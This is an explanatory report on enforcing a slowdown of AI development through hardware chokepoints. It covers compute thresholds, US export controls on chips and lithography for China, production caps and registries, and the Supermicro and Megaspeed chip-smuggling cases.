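# Enforcement chokepoints for slowing AI development

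## What a slowdown must control, and where it can do so

A slowdown of AI development is a rule that limits how capable new AI systems may become, or how soon. Proposals range from a short pause to a halt lasting decades, and nearly all target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Researchers look for chokepoints where such a rule could be enforced. These are stages in the making of AI that few actors control, so a rule applied there affects everyone at later stages. The main candidates are chip factories and their suppliers, the companies that rent out computing power, the data centres where chips run, the developers who train models, and an international body with authority over several of these at once.

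No worldwide limit of this kind exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the US export controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China, which began in October 2022, as the most developed working example of control over AI hardware. The US government designed them to hold back China while American firms continued. A slowdown would have to restrict American firms too, so the evidence from these controls applies only partly.

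### From lithography machine to training run

The supply chain for advanced chips starts with the machines that print their circuits. The patterns are too fine for ordinary light, so chip factories print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. The Dutch government decides which ones ASML may export, and it has already restricted sales to China in coordination with the US government.

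A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a factory, usually one owned by TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the processor. A step called advanced packaging then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms make HBM at scale. Because so few plants do this work, a government could set a production quota. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments license chip production up to a ceiling and that inspectors compare each factory's record of its wafer batches with what it makes and ships.

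Server makers then mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines. Control is harder at this stage because the machines fit in a lorry and may be resold several times. An export-control agency can require a licence for each sale abroad and customs officers can open crates, but neither necessarily knows where the chips end up. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a registry that would use a unique identifier to track every chip from the factory through each later owner.

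The chips then go to a data centre, where the owner links thousands of them with fast networking and supplies power and cooling. Local authorities grant the building permits, a utility provides the electricity, and inspectors can visit if the law allows it. Many developers don't own a data centre and instead use remote access, which means running work over a network on chips located elsewhere, usually rented from a cloud provider. The provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and it can cut the customer off. It can also carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, as banks do, to establish who the customer is and who owns or controls it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider would confirm the notice before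 giving them access to the chips.

The last stage is the training run, in which the developer feeds huge amounts of data through a neural network while computers adjust the network's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A regulator can require a licence before the run starts, but once the run ends, the product is a file.

### Why proposals fasten on computing power

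*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made an early, full argument for acting on hardware. It lists four inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms (the recipes for training), skilled people, and computing power, or "compute". Compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs.

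Compute is detectable, because a frontier run takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that may draw more than 100 megawatts and cost billions of dollars. One estimate put the number of data centres in that class at only about 140 in 2023. Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting the power, and a chip that is running one job cannot run another at the same time. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. And the supply is concentrated in the few firms already named. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that frontier AI cannot do without compute, noting that the amount used in training had doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

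Data and algorithms do badly on these tests because people can copy them very easily. Once a researcher has published a method, taking down the original doesn't stop people from using copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are hard to count and compare, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any of them.

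Trained models are even harder to control. A single copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it, so an inspector would have little idea which computers to check. Thieves can also take weights that a developer never released. Acting only after a dangerous model exists is therefore too late, which is why most proposals try to stop the training run.

The case has weak spots, and its advocates admit most of them. An owner could conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are calculating. Compute is also an imprecise measure of danger. Ansari lists several ways to get a stronger model without a larger training run: a developer can fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the computing that went into the original, transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one (distillation),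 or let the finished model calculate for longer before it answers. The strongest sceptic in that survey, Mueller, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over computing in general. That seems too strong while frontier training needs many thousands of specialised chips from a handful of makers, though Mueller would be right if developers could get the same results from ordinary computers.

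### Units and thresholds

One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, usually relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that full rated speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 32 years on one H100, or about twelve days on a thousand. Real runs fall well short of that speed. At half speed, which the paper assumes in its cost estimates, the times double.

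A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule forbids training, requires a licence or sends in monitors. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article by Pistillo and colleagues, bases the idea on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, with occasional surprising leaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, points out that developers can estimate training compute beforehand but learn what a model can do only after training it. This makes compute more practical to limit than capability, although a limit on capability would be more direct. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a paper meant to strengthen thresholds, acknowledges that they sort models by risk only roughly.

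Four proposals for an international regime give a figure. They are Scher's, Al Ramiah's, *A Narrow Path* (2025), in which Miotti and colleagues plan for 20 years without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the figures side by side. The last column below is calculated by division, assuming full rated speed.

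| Blueprint | Strict threshold (FLOP) | Lighter duties start at (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 12 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten class it as strict. Aguirre counts all the computing behind a model's output, including running the model, and adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second.

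Even so, the strict thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would take, so it would limit new training runs to less than some existing models used, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's cap was above what any system trained by March 2025 had used, so it would have let the largest runs grow for a while. A low limit is also harder to enforce because, according to MIRI, 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24 FLOP are much less noticeable than 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26.

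Any fixed computing limit weakens over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third of its level each year. *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for a moratorium, also started at 10^24 FLOP. At the estimated rate, a limit set there in October 2023 would have had to drop to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP by October 2026 to keep out the same capability. MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster. These efficiency gains are the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms along with hardware.

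### What any regime has to do

Compute thresholds are defined in operations, but enforcing them means controlling the chips that perform those operations. Koopmanschap and Barten, building on Scher and colleagues, divide this work into tasks according to where the chips are. The regime must start monitoring new chips as they leave the factory, find the chips that already exist, and restrict monitored chips to permitted uses, for instance by letting them run existing models while blocking large training runs.

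If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, the search for old ones happens only once, when the agreement starts. Most owners would presumably declare their chips, leaving only the rest to be found. Scher and colleagues argue against skipping this search, even though new chips soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unwatched chips rather than their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

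The tasks differ in whether there is a fallback when the more sophisticated methods fail. If monitors cannot tell what a declared site is doing, they can have its power cut. If chip tracking breaks down, governments can halt chip production at the few plants that matter. Hidden sites have no such fallback, because a site must be found before it can be shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites fails first as thresholds fall, though they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or diplomatic obstacles. Yet the search gets the least attention. By their count, the blueprints of Aguirre and of Al Ramiah and colleagues (including Koopmanschap) contain no method designed to find hidden sites.

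### Ways round the rule

An actor who wants to train above the threshold anyway has four main routes. The most familiar is smuggling, often through diversion, in which a legal buyer passes chips on to a person or country not allowed to have them.

A developer can offshore without false paperwork by building or renting in a country where the rule does not apply. Aguirre observes that a change of location is usually enough to escape a local ban. Remote access makes offshoring easier still, because no chips cross a border for customs officers to inspect.

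Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites joined by ordinary networks. Each site may look too small to matter. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an openly released language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Cloud providers that do not share customer records would struggle to notice such a split.

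Another route is a secret project, which depends on a hidden data centre, a site unknown to the authority with enough chips to break the rule. A declared data centre is one whose owner has reported it. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood the stakes. The routes combine easily, since a secret project also needs a source of chips.

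Who is trying to evade a control matters as much as how they do it. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states when assessing controls built into chips. A company will mostly look for flaws in software or licensing. A non-state group may attack the chip physically, and a state could plant a back door in a whole production run at the factory. A measure that makes cheating more expensive than complying may be enough for a company but useless against a government determined to win.

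### What to ask of each chokepoint

Enforcement depends on how many actors must comply and which governments have jurisdiction over them. The number of actors ranges from one, at ASML, through a few memory makers and large cloud companies to some tens of frontier developers. A small number helps only if a government with jurisdiction is willing to act. The Netherlands can stop an ASML shipment, but an American statute alone cannot get an inspector into a data centre in China.

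Enforcement also requires evidence of violations, which could come from shipping records, power bills, satellite images or whistleblowers. At present, regulators mostly rely on what developers report. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical means of checking reported training compute.

Measures differ greatly in how fast they take effect. A cloud provider can close an account the same day. A ban on new lithography machines leaves every existing chip running, and its effect builds up over years. Controls inside the chips would also be slow. One estimate in Ansari's survey is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips had them.

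Finally, some measures stop working below a certain size, which Koopmanschap and Barten call the enforcement breaking point. They find no such point for tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites, though both get harder as thresholds fall. They tentatively put the breaking point for finding undeclared sites at around 10,000 H100e, even when nobody is trying to hide. Running at full speed, a site of that size would pass the 10^24 limit in little more than a day but need more than three years to reach 10^27.

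## Chip factories and lithography machines: the controls on China

The US government and its allies have used the concentration of chipmaking to restrict China. Since 2019 they have kept it from buying EUV lithography machines, and between 2022 and 2024 they added controls on other chipmaking tools, finished AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. China has spent those years trying to get around the controls, so the results give a fair idea of how much a rule at this stage can achieve.

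### What each stage contributes

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds billions of transistors on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines, so more transistors fit on the same area. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has the shortest wavelength in commercial use. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, one of ASML's EUV machines costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and the technology took nearly two decades to perfect before entering commercial use in 2019. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

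A factory without EUV can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines are immersion models, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. Exposing the same layer of the chip several times can produce even finer lines, but it slows production and raises costs. ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com.

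The controls on DUV are looser than those on EUV. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, noted in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that most Chinese buyers could still get older immersion machines good enough to make AI processors. Potkin reported for Reuters in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that ASML earned roughly 16% of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026.

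The next stage is fabrication. TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces almost all of the world's most advanced processors. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, mass-produces chips at 7 nm. The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Yield, the share of chips that work, is a further handicap. IFP cites estimates of 5 to 20% for Huawei's AI chips and estimates 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

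The next step is packaging. A single processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers place several dies side by side, together with the memory, on a base of densely wired silicon called an interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two processor dies and eight stacks of memory this way. Virtually all American AI chips depend on TSMC's version of the technique, called CoWoS, and Nvidia alone used about 63% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. China is less far behind in packaging, because firms such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import many of the tools.

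The memory in the package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. IFP expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce 1.4% of the world total in 2026 (0.42 billion of 30 billion gigabits).

EUV machines look hardest to replace, since ASML still has no competitor. HBM is China's worst shortage at present, but CXMT already makes some. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT will raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. A cut in HBM supply takes effect sooner than a ban on EUV machines, because it affects chipmakers as soon as their stocks run out, whereas a ban on new machines does not affect those already running in Taiwan.

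### What the controls have achieved

IFP estimated in October 2025 that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026, mostly at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. (The B300 is an Nvidia chip worth about 3.8 H100s.) It expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1 to 2% as much. Feith (2026) presented these figures to a US Senate committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*. Feith is a fellow of the Hudson Institute, another think tank that wants tighter controls.

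Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026 with a combined computing power of 880,000 H100e, above IFP's range of roughly 235,000 to 610,000. Epoch AI compares this with 23 million H100e from Nvidia alone, which puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

Forecasters who favour the controls seem to have underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. The error is large relative to Huawei's output but hardly changes the comparison with the United States.

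Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 use HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. The split is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. IFP found in 2025 that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. It thought Huawei might not yet have made such chips in volume from Chinese parts.

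Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the American controls on it took effect, and have drawn on that stockpile since. A halt announced months in advance would give buyers worldwide the same reason to stockpile.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by then, leaving Nvidia with 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's chips will also do about nine times as much calculation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

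It is hard to say how much of this gap the controls caused, since Chinese chipmakers would probably have trailed for some years anyway. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to the controls, and Huawei's reliance on stockpiled and smuggled parts suggests that they do hurt. The controls have not cut China off from computing power, because Chinese companies also obtain foreign chips, some legally and some through smugglers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

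### China's own lithography machines

China's attempt to replace ASML has moved faster than many analysts expected, but it has not produced a working substitute. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered key parts. The government aims to make chips with it in 2028, but some experts thought 2030 was more likely, according to Engadget's *China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine built by ex-ASML employees*. By August 2026, the prototype had still made no chips (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

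In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source, one component of a lithography machine, and described it as 90% Chinese-made. The light source delivers 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found this far short of commercial needs and doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

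The DUV news is more substantial. In July 2026, Potkin's source said that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion machines. The plan was to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. James puts ASML's output at about 130 machines a year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because the five machines still need testing and, as analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out, building a handful is very different from supplying factories that run thousands of wafers. But the machines do give Chinese chipmakers a fallback if the Netherlands stops selling or servicing its own.

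The possible dates for Chinese EUV therefore range from 2028 to well past 2035. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at roughly 5 nm or coarser for the rest of the decade.

### Chips made abroad through intermediaries

The worst leak in the controls was at TSMC. Huawei could not order chips there openly, so another company ordered them for it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through a firm called Sophgo. IFP cites reports that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC by the end of that year, enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents. That is nearly twice IFP's highest forecast for Huawei's production in all of 2026.

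The US government responded with the foundry due-diligence rule, under which a foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry can drop the presumption if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if the order meets one of several other conditions. Packaging companies have the same duty.

In June 2026 Feith warned that Chinese firms might still be able to order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, tightened the rule as part of a regulation that deals mainly with remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that designers without approved or authorised status now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption. The remaining options depend on where the designer is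 located and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

Chipmakers had used a fast track through approved packaging companies for orders from designers in third countries. BIS cut it back sharply to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in those countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. The article also described fears of lost business at Samsung's foundry and at Korean packaging firms.

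The tighter rule also affects ordinary chips. Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's statement of how a chip will perform, and the rule covers even 16 and 14 nm processes, which are a decade old. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*), which put chips for phones, televisions and cars at risk. It is too early to know how many disguised orders the rule will stop.

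A worldwide slowdown would avoid part of this problem. The Sophgo purchase worked because TSMC was allowed to make AI chips for some customers but not others, so Huawei only needed to order through another company. If the limit applied to all AI chips, whoever ordered them, ordering through a shell company would not help. A customer could still pass off an AI chip as something else, so inspectors would have to check designs and finished chips instead of company registers. That seems easier, since the factory has both the design and the chip.

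### Halting, capping or registering production

Governments that wanted to slow AI everywhere could order factories to stop making AI chips, limit how many they make, or let them continue but register every chip that leaves. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chips through production, but only those by Scher and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap output.

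The effect of each policy depends on how quickly the world's stock of chips is growing. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, then for every unit of computing power sold last year, 0.4 units would have been sold the year before, 0.16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 1.67. Last year's sales would therefore make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Growth was faster in 2023, which would make last year's share slightly larger.

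The table shows how the total would change under each policy, with today's stock set at 1. It assumes that demand would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year and that nobody retires old chips.

| Policy from today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration only | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Cap at last year's sales | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Complete halt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

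After two years, a halt would leave the world with 16% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a cap at last year's sales would leave it with 35%. But neither would remove existing chips, which already provide enough computing power to exceed any of the proposed compute thresholds.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia is expected to produce another 23 million in 2026, so the total should be close to 40 million by the end of the year, even without other makers' new chips. One per cent of that compute, running at half its rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit in the four blueprints, in about two months.

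More efficient methods would add to this. At the historical rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a frozen stock of chips could do three times as much after a year. If chip production continued, more chips and better methods together would multiply what the stock could do by about 7.5 over the same year. Stopping the factories would remove much of the growth, but someone would still have to control how the existing chips are used.

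A halt is the simplest of these measures to check, because inspectors only have to confirm that a production line is idle. But it is hard to stop AI chips without stopping other products, since TSMC's advanced lines also make phone processors. Its CoWoS lines would be a better target, because TSMC reserves nearly all of that capacity for American AI chips. A halt on HBM alone would let more AI chips through. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which accounts for half of the company's 2026 output, already uses a slower memory instead of HBM, though this suits it to only part of the work of running a model.

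To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to measure chip output, not just detect it. The cap would also have to limit total computing power, because each new generation of chips is faster and a limit on their number would soon become ineffective. The 5.9 million chips expected from Nvidia in 2026 each have about as much computing power as four H100s. Governments would then have to divide the quota among companies and countries, which could be the hardest part to negotiate.

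Registering chips would not slow AI development by itself, but it would let authorities know where the chips are when they want to restrict their use. If sales kept rising at the present rate, a registry of new chips started today would cover 60% of the world's computing power after one year and 84% after two. All of today's chips would remain unregistered. A registry is more useful the earlier it starts, which is a reason to begin one before anyone has agreed on a slowdown.

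Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can yet get around these measures by secretly building a plant for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. That would change if efficiency gains made cruder chips sufficient for dangerous training runs. They suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips, so that inspectors would notice where a new plant was being built.

### Who would have to agree

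Besides blocking ASML's exports, the Netherlands could stop it from servicing machines it has already sold. Withdrawing service might hurt a factory sooner than a ban on new machines would. Taiwan has jurisdiction over most of TSMC's fabrication and packaging, and South Korea has jurisdiction over SK Hynix and Samsung, which make much of the world's HBM. Japan matters because its toolmakers supply other steps, such as DISCO, which makes machines that thin memory wafers before stacking.

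The United States has Micron, several leading toolmakers and TSMC's plant in Arizona, which has begun to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology, which gives it leverage over factories abroad. Even so, its allies have not fully matched its controls on China. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers keep selling China tools, parts and servicing, and that American companies do the same from offshore plants. A slowdown would require more from all these governments, because their leading companies would lose far more than their sales to China.

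If everyone else halted production and China refused, Huawei could keep adding to the world's stock of chips. On Epoch AI's median estimate, it could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese memory, or about 2.5% of the frozen world stock. That is a very small share of the world's computing power, but a single project running a million H100e at half speed would pass 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

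A hundredfold lead over China counts as success for export controls. But an agreement to slow AI sets an absolute limit, and China's own factories could make enough chips to exceed even the loosest limit proposed. Export controls could delay this and make it expensive, but only China's government could promise that it would not happen.

### The rival supply chain

Critics of the controls argue that they hasten the growth of a Chinese supply chain that no outside government can reach, and there is evidence for this. American Affairs, a US policy journal, describes two competing networks of Chinese toolmakers, one led by Huawei with thousands of affiliated companies, and says that AI competition with the United States is now the main force driving them. SMIC wants to expand its 7 and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030, according to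 Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, although its yields remain poor. Epoch AI sees a similar effect in software. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and what they learn could help Huawei improve its chips.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail even though the United States imposed no comparable controls on those industries. In this view, Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the chip controls began, and selling it better tools would only help it achieve that goal. IFP adds that China would create demand for Huawei's chips even if American chips were on sale, for instance by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure.

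These replies show that China would have built its own chip industry anyway, but not that the controls left its pace unchanged. The sudden effort on lithography suggests that the controls sped up some of the work, though they also took away tools that would have made it easier. The loss of tools has mattered more so far, since Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

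The objection is stronger when applied to a slowdown. Halting or tracking production is feasible now because there are few plants and most are in countries that cooperate with Washington. If Chinese machines, memory and processors become good enough, an agreement will have to cover a second complete supply chain, from lithography to packaging. The Chinese government would then have to let inspectors into an industry it has spent a decade building to escape foreign control.

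## Chip smuggling: the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

After leaving the factory, AI chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries. US export controls on China rely on each of these companies to sell only to permitted buyers. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from two cases. US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of sending servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later counted at Megaspeed's sites, and US authorities are investigating whether the company diverted chips to China.

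### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to break the export controls. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below follows the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Its claims remain allegations, although Sun has since pleaded guilty.

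Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. False documents named Company-1 as the final user, so the sales looked legal to Supermicro's compliance staff.

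Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but some of them may not have reached China. Prosecutors give a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the $510 million of servers would come to about 29,000 H100e.

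Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. The real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas. They later used some of the same replicas to try to pass a US Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer.

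Matching labels against sales records cannot detect this kind of fraud, but switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed it at once. The building was another clue. According to a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Running 80,000 chips of this type takes more than 100 megawatts, which no ordinary warehouse has, so an auditor might have learned more from the electricity bill than from counting boxes.

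Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court.

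Supermicro is not a defendant. Its internal inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*), though several agencies have subpoenaed the company. Taiwan also indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

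### Megaspeed's imports and its inventory

Megaspeed started in 2023 and soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The remaining 50,000, more than a third of the imports, would amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents, since most seem to be Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

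This is weaker evidence than an indictment. Some of the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI thinks anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them could have gone to China. It also believes that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different firms, so the two cases probably involve different chips.

The Megaspeed investigation has been slow. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued in November 2026. Commerce opened a case in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible transshipment. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. That month American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over and made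 it a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and gave no figure for diverted chips.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A company on this list needs a licence to buy American technology and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), but this is not a finding that diversion took place.

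Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and points out that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's prime minister told reporters on 24 November that his government had investigated Huang and found no basis for prosecution. The government is still looking into whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

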